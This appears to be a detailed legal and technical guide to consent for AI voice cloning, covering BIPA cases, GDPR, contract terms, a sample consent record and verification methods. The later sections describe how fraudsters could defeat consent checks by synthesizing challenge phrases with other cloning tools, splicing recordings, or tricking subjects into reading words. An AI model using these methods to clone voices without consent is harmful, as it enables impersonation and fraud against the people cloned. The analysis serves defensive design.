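*Delgado v. Meta* raises the same question about voices. Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user in Illinois, alleges that Meta collected her voiceprint when she used audio functions on Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her, and asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. Judge Susan Illston refused in a ruling unsealed on 25 June 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

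Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, gives the fullest account of Illston's reasoning. She held that Meta need not have identified Delgado by her voice, because "BIPA applies if it could". Delgado had evidence that Meta could link recordings to users through their accounts and through software that estimates which user a piece of data belongs to, which was enough to require a trial. Illston rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires enrolment, in which a user formally submits a voice sample under their name. She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

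Meta asked for permission to appeal immediately. According to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), it wants a higher court to decide whether a recording counts as a voiceprint merely because a company could convert it into data that would identify the speaker. Meta's concern is reasonable, because speaker-matching software is free to download, so on a broad reading of Illston's test, any company with recordings and a customer list could be holding voiceprints. But the opposite rule would let a company stockpile recordings with names attached and later start identifying people. BIPA requires the release before collection, which suggests that the legislature wanted to prevent this.

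A cloning service is in a worse position than Meta on either view. Meta can argue that it never turned Delgado's recordings into measurements, but a service that uses speaker embeddings does this for every voice. Its encoder is trained to tell speakers apart, and the service usually stores the resulting embedding in an account with the customer's name and a label for the voice. *Zellmer* might still help the service with an unlabelled clip from an unknown person, but it would not help much with the customer's own voice.

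### The suits over training data

In May 2026 seven Illinois broadcasters, podcasters and audiobook narrators, including the television journalist Carol Marin, filed proposed class actions alleging that companies had collected their voiceprints while training speech models. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists the defendants as Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. No court has found that any of these companies extracted a voiceprint in training.

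The complaint against Google alleges that the company trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, that the plaintiffs' recordings were among them, and that the voiceprints are now stored in the models' parameters, where nobody can delete them individually. It relies on Google's published research, which describes breaking audio into tokens that capture details including "speaker characteristics or recording conditions". The plaintiffs want damages and an order that Google destroy the models or retrain them without the data. Destroying or retraining models could cost a large developer much more than damages.

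Google and Meta filed their motions to dismiss in late July. According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026), Google says it trains on licensed YouTube content and that the complaint alleges no facts showing it extracts voiceprints or produces a voice the public would recognise as a plaintiff's. Meta says there is no support for the claim that it used these recordings. Both motions appear to be undecided.

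Google makes the technical argument in more detail in its brief in the Lyria case, which is before a different judge. It argues that a voiceprint must isolate the features of one person's voice, and that the musicians themselves describe a process in which Google anonymised recordings, cut them up and mixed them together. It adds that the musicians had not found any voiceprints in Magenta RealTime, a related model whose 800 million parameters anyone can download.

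The argument about Magenta RealTime is weaker than it looks because Section 15(b) forbids unauthorised collection. A developer could violate it by computing voiceprints during training, even if it then discarded them and they left no trace in the finished parameters. The result may therefore depend on training details that outsiders can't see. A model like ZONOS3-Mini, which takes a speaker embedding as input, normally needs an embedding for each training clip, and computing these looks a lot like measuring individual voices, whereas a model that learns to continue a recording needs no separate speaker embedding. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the developer could connect the measurements to people, which may be easier for podcasts because they usually name the host.

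Two pieces of evidence in these cases bear on consent checks. The first is a privacy notice for ProducerAI, another Google music product, in which Google tells users that "the models may extract a biometric voiceprint from your vocal recording". Google replies that the notice covers its users' uploads, not the musicians' recordings. But a cloning service also processes its users' uploads. The second is the consent statement for Google's custom voices, which the Marin plaintiffs use to argue that Google knew how to ask for permission and chose not to. If courts accept this as a sign of recklessness, a company that checks consent for its customers' clones will face more legal risk over its training data than one that never checks. That would create an unfortunate incentive not to check, much like the incentive in *Waits*.

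### Texas and the European Union

Texas has a biometric statute too, section 503.001 of its Business and Commerce Code, which also lists voiceprints. A company must inform the person and get consent before capturing an identifier for a commercial purpose, but the consent need not be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Texas has still obtained larger payments than any BIPA class action. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024, and Google settled for $1.375 billion in 2025 over claims that included voiceprints from Google Assistant. Because both cases settled, neither established what counts as a voiceprint.

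An amendment that took effect in January 2026 exempts AI model training from the Texas statute, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A suit like Marin's would therefore probably fail in Texas even if the attorney general brought it. Speaker matching benefits less from the exemption, because its purpose is to confirm that a particular person is speaking.

Some companies withhold voice features in Illinois and Texas. Loevy & Loevy's complaint against Meta alleges that the company offers AI voice translation for Reels videos everywhere in the United States except those two states.

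In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person, unless an exception applies. Private companies usually rely on explicit consent, which the person must be able to refuse without unfair pressure and withdraw at any time. A service that relies on this exception should offer an alternative to the voiceprint check, such as a video call with a staff member. Fines for breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

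Under Article 9, the test is the purpose of the processing, whereas in *Delgado* it was what the company could do. An embedding that only steers a synthetic voice may fall outside Article 9, because the service is not trying to identify anyone. The same embedding falls inside it once the service uses it to check that the person at the microphone is the person in the clip. The consent check may therefore be subject to stricter GDPR rules than the cloning itself, to which the ordinary rules still apply.

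### Checking consent without consent

A consent check arguably violates BIPA whenever it detects that a customer has uploaded someone else's voice, even if the service gave the customer written notice and collected a signed release. The customer reads a challenge phrase, a new sentence issued for that session, and the software compares the reading with the uploaded clip. If the two match, the check complies with BIPA because the release covers both recordings, which come from the same person. If they don't match, the clip probably contains the voice of another person, whom the service has just measured without notice or a release.

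Suppose that in 2% of 10,000 clips from Illinois, the voice belongs to someone other than the person who read the consent statement. The service has then made voiceprints of 200 strangers. Damages under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) would come to $200,000 at the rate for negligent violations and $1 million at the rate for reckless ones. BIPA has no exception for preventing fraud.

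This argument against checking is weaker than it first appears, because a service that clones through speaker embeddings has to compute one from the clip anyway. If it dropped the check and relied on an attestation, it would still measure the same 200 strangers' voices, and would then clone them too. The check adds a measurement only where the cloning model continues the clip directly, without an embedding. The service can also cite *Zellmer*, because comparing two recordings shows that the stranger is not the reader without showing who the stranger is. That defence is weaker if the customer has typed the stranger's name into the label.

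The problem is more serious for a no-go list. To refuse clones of politicians, for example, a service would store a voiceprint for each politician and compare every upload with all of them. *Zellmer* is little help here because the purpose is to identify people. The politicians and the people in the uploads may not have agreed to any of this. The closest litigation concerns Fireflies.AI, which transcribes meetings. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* describes a complaint alleging that the company's speaker recognition stores voiceprints of every participant, including people who never opened an account.

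Under *Rosenbach*, people can sue without having suffered harm, and a class action needs only a few willing plaintiffs. A service could therefore be sued even though a politician it refused to clone, or a person it protected from fraud, seems unlikely to sue. Explicit consent under the GDPR has the same gap, since the service can't ask a person it hasn't identified.

### Designs that avoid measuring strangers

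The simplest solution is to refuse uploads and clone only from the live consent recording. Current models need so little speech that the subject can sign the notice, read the challenge phrase and supply the reference audio in one session. The service then has no upload to compare with the live recording, and it measures only the voices of people who have signed, unless someone plays a recording or a clone into the microphone. Matching wouldn't reliably catch that either. The main drawback is that this design excludes people who have already lost their voices and is less convenient for studios with high-quality archive recordings.

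A service that needs to accept uploads should get the signature first, then compute both embeddings in temporary memory, compare them and delete them immediately, keeping the signed notice and the result. Deletion doesn't undo a collection that section 15(b) forbade, but it makes claims over retention and disclosure much harder to bring and leaves less data that could identify a stranger. The consent recording is harder to handle, because the service will want it as evidence if the subject later denies agreeing, yet a recording filed under a name is roughly what Delgado complains about. The notice should therefore state that the service will keep the recording and for how long.

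Running the comparison on the user's own phone may also help. In August 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Samsung because the users had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. But local processing is no guarantee. In June a judge let a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app advance, according to Bilyk's *Apple can't shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026). Local processing is also a poor fit for fraud prevention, because a fraudster controls the phone and can alter the result.

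A cloning service that hires a vendor to do the matching may still face biometric privacy claims. Proskauer's *Recent Partial Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Privacy Suit* describes a case in which Microsoft, which supplied cloud services to a company that scanned salespeople's faces, won dismissal of some of the claims against it. The ruling may reassure cloud hosts, but a cloning service that orders the matching more closely resembles the company that did the scanning. Passing the recordings to a vendor could also count as disclosure, so the release should name the vendor.

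A service that keeps a no-go list can invite public figures to enrol and sign a release. The releases cover the voiceprints on the list, but the list omits anyone who doesn't respond. The service can then screen the live reading instead of the uploaded clip, because the reader has signed a notice that mentions the screening. If the matching step has already confirmed that the clip is in the same voice, screening the clip separately would add little.

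## What a consent should say, and how it ends

A biometric release lets a service measure a voice but doesn't determine what anyone may do with the clone. The subject's consent therefore also has to cover the uses, the customer, the languages, the pay and the end date. The statements that the big cloning companies have subjects read aloud leave out most of this.

### The words the subject reads aloud

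OpenAI and Google use the same English consent sentence, apart from the company name. The speaker begins with "I am the owner of this voice" and then consents to the company using it "to create a synthetic voice model". Microsoft and Hugging Face use different wording.

| Company | Speaker's name | Customer's name | What the speaker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | No | OpenAI may create a synthetic model of the voice |
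| Google, in Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* | No | No | Google may create a synthetic model of the voice |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | The customer will create and use a synthetic version of the voice |
| Hugging Face | No | No | A named model may generate audio with the voice |

Taken literally, the OpenAI and Google sentences permit the company to build a model without mentioning its use. A customer could fairly reply that voice models are built to be used, so the speaker must have expected this one to be. That argument works for an ordinary support line but is much weaker for a political advertisement, which a speaker might never have imagined.

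Microsoft's sentence is better on identity and scope because it ties a named speaker to a named customer. But the speaker says only that they are "aware" of what will happen, and people can be aware of things they object to. Hugging Face's sentence has the clearest verb, since the speaker gives consent or agrees, but it leaves out the person or business running the model.

A subject can't fix these gaps while reading the consent script. OpenAI rejects a recording that departs from its script, so a subject who adds "for this audiobook only" will fail the check. OpenAI also lets a customer use one consent recording for several voices by the same actor, so consent recorded for a calm support voice could later cover an angry one made from a different clip.

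Consent sentences are short and fixed so that software can recognise them. Google limits the recording to ten seconds, which is too short to read out a licence. It makes sense for the recording to show who agreed and to mention a signed document that sets the limits of the consent. If the provider doesn't allow the recording to mention the document, the customer can make a second recording that does and file it with the contract.

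### Uses, customers and languages

The U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026), usually called the NO FAKES bill, would make a licence to clone a living person valid only if it is in writing, is signed by the person or an authorised representative, and includes a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses". Probably none of the spoken sentences above would meet the last condition. The bill has not become law.

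California already uses the same test for people who work under contract. Its AB 2602, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927*, makes a clause unenforceable if all three of these are true:

- The clause allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It has no reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose agreement expressly covers replicas.

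Suppose a narrator signs a contract that lets a publisher simulate her voice in any medium. Under AB 2602, the publisher can't enforce that clause for new performances if she had no lawyer or union. If her lawyer negotiated it and she initialled clearly stated commercial terms, the publisher can enforce it, however vague the uses are. A narrator without a lawyer is also bound if the clause describes the uses properly. An exception weakens the law further, because a missing description doesn't matter if the uses fit the rest of the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording.

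California's statute does not define "reasonably specific". Davis Wright Tremaine's *State Laws Regulating AI in Entertainment Industry* (2025) reports an example from AB 2602's author of a clause that fails this standard, in which a "Player" consents to the use of the player's name and "voice (actual or simulated)". New York has a similar law for contracts signed or changed from January 2025.

The contracts of SAG-AFTRA, the US union for actors and broadcasters, offer examples of specific wording. According to *Digital Replicas 101*, the union's guide to its 2023 film and television contracts, a producer cannot get blanket consent. The actor must consent to the use of a replica in another film just before that use, not when first hired. The exception is a planned group of films, such as a trilogy, if the producer identifies and describes each one and employs the actor on all of them. For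 a television series, the producer must describe the use in each episode, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. Consent*.

Advertising needs looser limits because campaigns add commercials over time. DLA Piper's *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025) describes contracts under which one consent can cover later commercials for the same advertiser and product line, if the consent describes them and production begins within the period in which the advertiser may use the original. The 2025 deal extended that period to 24 months.

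Video games raise a different problem, because a character may speak lines that nobody has written yet. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* reports that an employer must disclose whether the replica will generate speech live, as a chatbot does, and whether the material will include content such as profanity or racial slurs. Anyone licensing a voice to a chatbot company should want the same two disclosures.

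A consent should list languages separately, because a clone can speak ones the subject never learned, and the subject may then be unable to judge what it is saying. According to Google's documentation, a voice copied from American English can also speak German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contracts let producers dub an actor with a replica without asking, since older agreements already allowed dubbing. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes a reversal of this rule for productions that start filming from July 2027. Members ratified that agreement in June 2026, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

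A performer hired for an ordinary recording needs a clause that restricts AI use. Equity New Zealand's template *Voice Actor Generative AI Agreement* (2025) forbids the other party to license or sell the original files without written permission, or to use the voice for AI without the actor's knowledge and consent. Lehrman had only an assurance in Fiverr messages.

### Duration and pay

The NO FAKES bill would limit a living adult's licence to ten years. A longer licence would be valid "only to the extent" that it stays within the limit, so a perpetual one would probably lapse after ten years instead of being void from the start. The person could grant an exclusive licence but could not sell the right outright.

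These limits would apply only to licences signed after the bill becomes law. Companies therefore have a reason to collect broad, perpetual licences now, and a subject who signs a licence today should insist on an end date. The bill also exempts licences governed by a union agreement that deals with replicas. That makes sense where the union has bargained well, but it leaves performers dependent on the terms their union obtained.

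SAG-AFTRA's contracts mostly tie pay to the work that the clone replaces. In film, the producer estimates in good faith how many days the actor would have worked, and pays at least the daily minimum for each. In commercials, the producer pays 1.5 session fees for each commercial that uses a replica in place of an in-person performance, plus the usual payments for airing it. In games, Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* gives a rate of one session fee per 300 generated lines of about ten words, or about 3,000 words. Live generation has no fixed number of lines, and its minimum is 7.5 times the standard scale, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*.

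Voice marketplaces pay much less predictably. Under ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026), which governs voices that people share with other customers, rewards depend on how much text customers generate and which plan they pay for. Use on a free plan earns nothing. For conversations run by AI agents, the rate is at most $0.01 a minute, so 1,000 hours would earn the subject no more than $600.

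Pay based on use only works if the subject can find out how the replica was used. The games agreement requires a report, within 90 days of release, that lists the characters a replica voiced and explains how the employer calculated the payment. Such a report is worth requiring even where the fee is flat, because it may be the only way a subject learns that a customer has gone beyond the agreed uses.

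### Withdrawing consent

Withdrawal works best on a hosted clone, because the provider can delete the voice and block new requests for it. OpenAI's service, for example, returns an error for a voice that someone has deleted or revoked. But the provider may hold other material. Workflow Corporation, which offers cloned voices through a radio product, tells users that it stores data derived from the voice, every piece of generated audio and the script behind it. A withdrawal clause should name all of these, along with the original clip and any model file trained on the subject. If a customer has downloaded a model file, deleting the provider's copy doesn't remove the customer's.

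Finished recordings can usually stay in use after consent ends. ElevenLabs' terms leave existing audio available after a subject withdraws. The NO FAKES bill would similarly let a licensed work stay in use after the licence ends, "in a manner consistent with the terms of that license". An audiobook could stay on sale, but the publisher could not generate a new chapter. Because continued use must follow the licence's terms, a subject could probably negotiate an end to sales as well. A live chatbot would have to stop, since each new sentence is a new performance that the expired licence doesn't cover.

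Customers reasonably want some warning before they lose a voice mid-project. ElevenLabs lets a subject choose a notice period of three months to two years, according to its *What is a notice period?*, during which customers who have already saved the voice can keep generating speech with it. Without a notice period, every user loses access immediately. Subjects earn more for longer periods, and they can lengthen the period later but not shorten it.

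Two years is a long time for a subject to be unable to stop a clone that says things they hate. ElevenLabs offers optional moderation of the text, but if a subject turns it on later, it applies only to new users of the voice. A better clause would allow a notice period for permitted uses and let the subject stop all other uses immediately. The games agreement comes close, because consent lapses if the use no longer matches the description. It also suspends consent during a strike. A notice period cannot delay a subject's withdrawal of GDPR consent to the voiceprint.

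The clone may also pass to a new owner. In its *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Interactive*, SAG-AFTRA holds that a company that buys a bankrupt studio's assets needs new consent under the union's agreement for independent games. Under the 2026 film agreement, a producer who transfers a replica remains responsible for it unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the same duties in writing. People without a union need a clause that forbids transfer, because a buyer may otherwise assume that the permission came with the files.

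### Children, patients, heirs and agents

The standard spoken sentences are written for an adult who can talk. A parent can't truthfully claim to own a child's voice, and OpenAI's instructions include no alternative wording.

**Children.** The NO FAKES bill would require a court to approve a minor's licence, which would end after five years or at 18, whichever comes first. Union productions would be exempt from these rules too, so a child actor's protection would depend on the union's contract and state law. The 2026 film agreement bars producers from using a minor's replica in nude or simulated sexual scenes. A commercial service could reasonably refuse to clone children at all, but it should make an exception for medical cases like that of the young patient whose voice doctors restored. The bill's licence rules arguably wouldn't apply to her, because she isn't licensing her clone to anyone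 when she speaks through it.

**People who can no longer speak.** Someone who expects to lose their voice should record the sample and the consent together while they still can, and state that the consent continues after that. Someone who has already lost it can sign or type their agreement in front of a witness who knows them, such as a doctor. If they can't do that, someone with legal authority to act for them has to sign, and the record should include proof of that authority and anything known about what the patient wanted. Handling these cases takes staff time.

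**Heirs.** Under the bill, control over a dead person's voice and likeness would last ten years. The owner could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing authorised public use in the last two years of each period and filing a notice with the Copyright Office. An estate that authorised no public use would lose the right after ten years, so the rule would reward estates for continuing to authorise it.

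The bill also sets looser requirements for licences granted after the subject's death. These must be signed and in writing, but the rule for them doesn't mention a description of uses, which a living subject's licence must include. An heir might therefore be able to license the subject's voice or likeness without saying how it will be used. The subject can prevent some of this by stating in the original consent whether anyone may generate new speech after their death. Under the 2023 film contracts, an actor's consent doesn't automatically end at death. If the actor never consented, the producer needs permission from the estate, whoever else controls the likeness, or the union. A service that deals with an heir should ask for a will or court document and check whether other heirs share the right.

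**Agents.** The bill would accept the signature of an authorised representative. This is convenient for busy actors, but a fraudster could pose as a representative by setting up an email address. An agent can negotiate the uses and the fee, but the service should still get a recording from the subject whenever the subject is alive and able to speak.

### A worked consent record

Some services have recorded very little about consent. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* describes a move from a record with only a name and an email address to a checked recording that the company keeps. Microsoft's record includes the speaker, the company, the language, the project and the dates, but the only place for permitted uses or an end date is a free-text description.

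The record below has fields for both. In this invented example, Helen Price is a narrator in Chicago, Marlow Audio is a publisher, and Tern Speech is the service that hosts her clone.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Helen Price, adult. Tern checked her passport on a video call on 7 December 2026 |
| Signatory | Helen. Her agent negotiated the fee but did not sign |
| Customer | Marlow Audio only. A new owner needs a new signature |
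| Provider | Tern Speech, hosted. Marlow cannot download the clone |
| Source audio | 40 seconds that Helen recorded on 7 December. No older recordings |
| Permitted uses | Narration of one named novel, corrections to it and one trailer |
| Excluded uses | Other advertising, politics, sexual content, live conversation and AI training |
| Languages | English. Spanish only after Helen approves a sample and signs again |
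| Term | 7 December 2026 to 6 December 2029 |
| Pay | $250 per finished hour, with a usage report within 90 days of release |
| Voiceprint notice | A separate signed page on what Tern measures, why, and for how long it keeps the data |
| Withdrawal | By email, with 30 days' notice. Immediate if Marlow goes beyond the permitted uses |
| After the end | Tern deletes the clone, embedding and source clip within seven days. Marlow may keep selling the finished book |
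| After death | No new speech. Payments go to Helen's estate |
| Spoken statement | "I am Helen Price. Marlow Audio may clone my voice under the agreement I signed today." |
| Evidence | The statement, the time of recording, the result of the check and the signed agreement |

Tern has to keep the record longer than the clone, because the audiobook will still be on sale after 2029 and someone may question whether Helen agreed to it. The agreement and the result of the check are easy to keep, since neither contains her voice. The spoken statement does contain her voice, so the voiceprint notice should also give a deletion date for it that takes BIPA's retention limit into account.

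## Checking that a speaker has consented

Helen Price's invented consent record includes the result of a check, but services vary widely in what they check. A cloning service normally receives an audio file from a customer it has never met and has to work out whether the person in the file agreed. Most services combine two or three of the seven common methods.

The last column of the table shows which of the three requirements for proof of consent (identity, intent and scope) each method does not meet. The entries apply when the audio is a genuine recording of a person.

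| Method | What the service receives | What it compares | What causes a refusal | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A ticked box, or a typed name | Nothing | An empty field | Identity, intent and scope |
| Fixed phrase | A recording of a standard statement | The words with the script | A wrong or missing word | Identity, most of scope, and whether the consent is recent |
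| Challenge phrase | A recording of a sentence issued for this session | The words with that sentence | A wrong word, or an expired or used challenge | Identity and scope, and intent if the sentence doesn't mention cloning |
| Cloning only from the consent recording | One recording, which is also the voice sample | The words with the script | A wrong word | Scope |
| Speaker matching | The consent recording and a separate sample | The two voices | A score below the threshold | Intent and scope |
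| Liveness check | Audio straight from a microphone | The sound with signs of playback or synthesis | Signs that no one is speaking | Intent and scope, and identity unless the service also matches voices |
| Human review | Documents, recordings or a call | The evidence with the request | A reviewer who isn't convinced | Whatever the reviewer didn't look at |

### Taking the customer's word

Until September 2026, a customer could clone a voice through Speechify, a text-to-speech company, by typing in the speaker's full name and email address. In *voice cloning ethics*, Speechify described this as consent "enforced by design" and promised that every way of cloning a voice required it. Every clone did need a consent record, but a fraudster could make one up.

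For its professional clones, ElevenLabs requires the speaker to pass a test at a microphone. For instant clones, which need only a short clip, the main safeguard is the customer's promise. ConductAtlas, a site that annotates companies' policies, notes that ElevenLabs' safety policy makes users responsible for getting consent. As with Alania-2, the stricter check applies to the closer likeness, but a customer who can't pass it may still be able to make an instant clone.

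An attestation has some value after the fact, because a false one gives the service a reason to close the account and gives a court evidence of dishonesty. A promise may also be the only safeguard for a voice with no recorded subject. OpenAI does not ask for a consent recording when a customer creates a voice from a written description, but it forbids the customer from requesting an imitation of a named person.

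### Fixed phrases

In a fixed-phrase check, the customer submits a recording of the speaker reading the provider's standard statement, and software checks the words. OpenAI publishes its sentence in 16 languages and rejects any recording that departs from it. Google Cloud doesn't let customers substitute their own script either. A fixed phrase is much better than an attestation because hardly anyone says such a sentence by accident, so a fraudster is unlikely to find it in the speaker's podcasts.

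Because every speaker reads the same sentence, a consent recording can be reused. A studio that recorded an actor's consent for one project could submit the same file for another project a year later, and the words would still be right. OpenAI ties each stored consent to one project, so its reference number doesn't work elsewhere, but the studio could upload the audio again.

Microsoft makes a consent recording harder for another company to reuse by having the speaker say their own name and the customer's. According to Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project*, the customer must also type in both names, and the company name has to match the one in the recording. A rival that obtained the file would have to enter another company's name, which Microsoft could notice. But the recording doesn't have to be live, since Microsoft accepts an uploaded file or a web address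 where the file is stored.

Google checks consent only once, when the customer sends the consent recording and the reference audio and receives a voice cloning key. The customer stores the key, and several devices can use it at the same time. Anyone who obtains a copy of the key may be able to use the voice without a new consent recording, so the customer has to guard the key as carefully as the recording.

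### Challenge phrases

With a challenge phrase, the comparison is the same as with a fixed phrase, but the speaker couldn't have recorded the answer in advance.

xAI's *Clone your voice*, from Elon Musk's AI company, gives an example made of six unrelated words: lantern, river, copper, meadow, harbor, pine. If the service drew each word from a list of 2,000, there would be $2000^6$ possible phrases, or about 64 billion billion. Nobody has an old recording of the right one. A fraudster with many hours of the subject's speech could cut out the six words and join them together, but the result would probably sound disjointed. A full sentence is harder to assemble this way. Hugging Face recommends accepting audio only from a microphone, partly to rule out edited recordings.

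Reading random words aloud doesn't prove that the speaker meant to consent. A fraudster could open a session, phone the subject and ask them to read six words to test the line. The voice would be genuine and the phrase new, but the subject wouldn't know what the words were for. An expiry time doesn't help much because the call takes less than a minute. Hugging Face's consent sentences make this trick much harder because the speaker has to state their consent explicitly.

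In the Hugging Face demonstration, a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, writes the consent sentence. The published code takes the first line of the model's output without checking that it mentions consent. A model that small will sometimes ignore part of its instructions, so a commercial service should test each sentence for the essential words before showing it. The service could also write the consent part itself and leave only the rest to the model.

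### Why a new sentence doesn't stop synthetic speech

Replay fails because no recording of the subject saying the challenge phrase exists yet, but speech software can create one. Someone with a clip of the subject can type the phrase into a different cloning tool and submit the output. The words will be correct, and speaker matching won't necessarily catch the fake. Zyphra's measurements showed that a good clone can score as high as a genuine recording.

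A short expiry time on a challenge only rules out slow methods of generating speech. ZONOS3-Mini generates speech in real time on a phone, so a challenge that gives an honest speaker time to read a sentence also gives the software time to generate it. Testers have used similar methods to defeat commercial checks.

A fraudster who can pass the check with a clone already has a clone, which limits the harm of this attack. But they may want the hosted service because it produces better sound from rough recordings or supports other languages. They also gain a consent record, held by a reputable company, that appears to show the subject agreeing. If the subject later complains, that record will look like evidence against them. A service therefore shouldn't treat a passed challenge as conclusive in a dispute.

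A challenge phrase still stops the many people who have only a clip of the speaker and don't think of using a second tool to fake the phrase. Anyone who does fake it has to take a deliberate, fraudulent step.

### Cloning the consent recording itself

Building the clone from the consent recording is the simplest way to avoid measuring strangers' voices. It also helps to prove identity, because the service copies the same voice that is heard giving consent.

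Hugging Face's consent gate asks the speaker to say two sentences totaling about 20 words, which takes roughly eight seconds at an ordinary pace. One sentence states consent. The other is neutral and adds a variety of sounds, because a clone needs examples of many vowels and consonants. Once the words match the requested text, the recording goes straight to the cloning model. Hugging Face also suggests a version in which the speaker consents to the use of older uploaded files. That version loses the main advantage, since the service would again need to check that the files contain the speaker's voice.

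Descript, an audio and video editor, has a commercial version. Descript's *Create a custom voice clone* gives the statement, which is 63 words long, or about 25 seconds of speech. The first sentence asks Descript to create an artificial version of the voice, and most of the rest is a simple description of the Earth. Descript previously collected a spoken "Voice ID", in which the speaker gave their name, and at least ten minutes of training audio. Descript says it filtered out any voices in the training audio that didn't match the Voice ID. The new method is simpler and leaves nothing to filter, but the statement no longer includes the speaker's name.

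The Descript method is limited as a consent check because the wording is the same every time and the customer may upload the statement when making a clone for someone else. A person who once sent the recording to a colleague therefore can't tell whether the colleague has used it again. The statement also refers to a voice "that I can use", where "I" is the speaker, which doesn't fit well when a colleague will be typing the words.

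A clone made from the consent statement also copies its delivery, so an actor who wants both a casual and a formal voice has to record the statement twice. Judging by Alania-2's results, though, Descript's longer script probably gives a closer likeness than eight seconds of speech would.

### Speaker matching

If a service accepts a voice sample separate from the consent recording, it needs speaker matching to check that both come from the same person. Zohaib Ahmed (2024), chief executive of the cloning company Resemble AI, told US senators in April 2024 that his company required a consent clip in the voice to be cloned. Users whose clip didn't match the other recordings could not create the voice. OpenAI also rejects mismatched speakers, and it requires the voice sample to contain at least five seconds of speech, excluding silence.

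Matching can show that two recordings sound like the same person, but it can't identify that person. If a customer names the speaker as Jane Doe but Mary Roe recorded both clips, the clips will still match. The wrong name doesn't matter if the only question is whether the voice belongs to the person who agreed, but it does if the service has to find the speaker later, or if Mary imitated a famous Jane Doe in both recordings.

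Genuine speakers can also fail verification. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* advises speakers to make the microphone recording sound like the audio they uploaded, with a similar style and no background noise. Microsoft asks for the same settings, environment and speaking style in both recordings. An actor who uploads a ten-year-old studio recording and then reads a phrase into a laptop may fail because of differences in the microphone, the room or their voice.

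The service also has to limit how many times someone can try. If the threshold lets through 1% of strangers on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If a voice check wrongly accepts 1% of impostor attempts and each attempt is independent, an impostor has about a 5% chance of passing within five attempts and a 63% chance within 100. One stranger's attempts aren't really independent, because the same voice tends to get similar scores, but a determined impostor can vary the delivery and the microphone. ElevenLabs makes people who fail all their attempts wait 24 hours before trying again.

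Ahmed's company also developed Resemblyzer, an open-source speaker-verification model. *Our Commitment to Consent* (Ahmed, 2024) presents it as a way to ensure that the person consenting matches the voice in the dataset. Publishing the model lets outsiders find its mistakes, but it also lets a fraudster test a fake before submitting it, if the company still relies on the same model.

### Liveness checks

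A liveness check tests whether a person is speaking now, which would make it much harder to pass a consent check with synthetic speech. Software can check the sound for traces left by a loudspeaker or a speech generator. Many cloning services instead have the speaker record directly in a browser or app. This makes submitting a file less convenient, but someone can still play a recording through a loudspeaker beside the microphone or feed it in with software that poses as a microphone.

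xAI presents its live check as stronger than that. In xAI's *Custom Voices*, the company announced that speakers read a phrase that its software transcribes and matches in real time, "confirming intent and presence". It then compares the voice in that phrase with the voice in a longer recording. The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech* reported xAI's conclusion that nobody could clone an existing recording or another person's voice.

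The method doesn't fully support that conclusion. Real-time transcription shows that the right words arrived on time, but a speech generator can produce those words. xAI's example phrases don't mention cloning, so saying one doesn't show that the speaker intends to be cloned. xAI's product page also lets users upload the longer recording, which could be years old. That isn't a flaw if the speaker is present to say the phrase, but it means that xAI can clone a voice from an existing recording.

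Speechify puts a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies generated audio, in its speech. It also offers a tool that checks whether a recording came from its software and returns a yes or no with a confidence score. Any company with such a tool could run it on consent recordings and refuse those that its own software generated. This would cost little to run and would stop a customer from using one of the company's clones to authorise another, but it wouldn't catch speech from another company or from an open-weight model.

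### Human review

A human reviewer can consider evidence that software can't, such as a contract that covers only one audiobook, a phone call to the speaker at a number found independently, or a doctor's letter. Human review is therefore the only method here that can check the scope of consent in detail. It is slow, and a reviewer who looks only at a PDF can be fooled by a forgery.

ElevenLabs combines an automatic test with human review. To verify a professional voice clone, the speaker reads lines into a microphone, and ElevenLabs' *Verify PVC verification captcha* describes an API call that returns "ok" or an error. If genuine speakers keep failing, support staff can investigate and clear the failed attempts. Customers can also request manual verification with supporting documents, according to Tessl's *PVC Verification*, a copy of the documentation for ElevenLabs' software.

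Some systems record only that a review took place. In an example from *Create speaker verification*, by the text-to-speech provider BeyondWords, the customer sends a link to a consent document and a note that reads "Verified by legal team". The note is useful for later audits, but if the customer's own lawyers did the review, it is still an attestation, though a better documented one.

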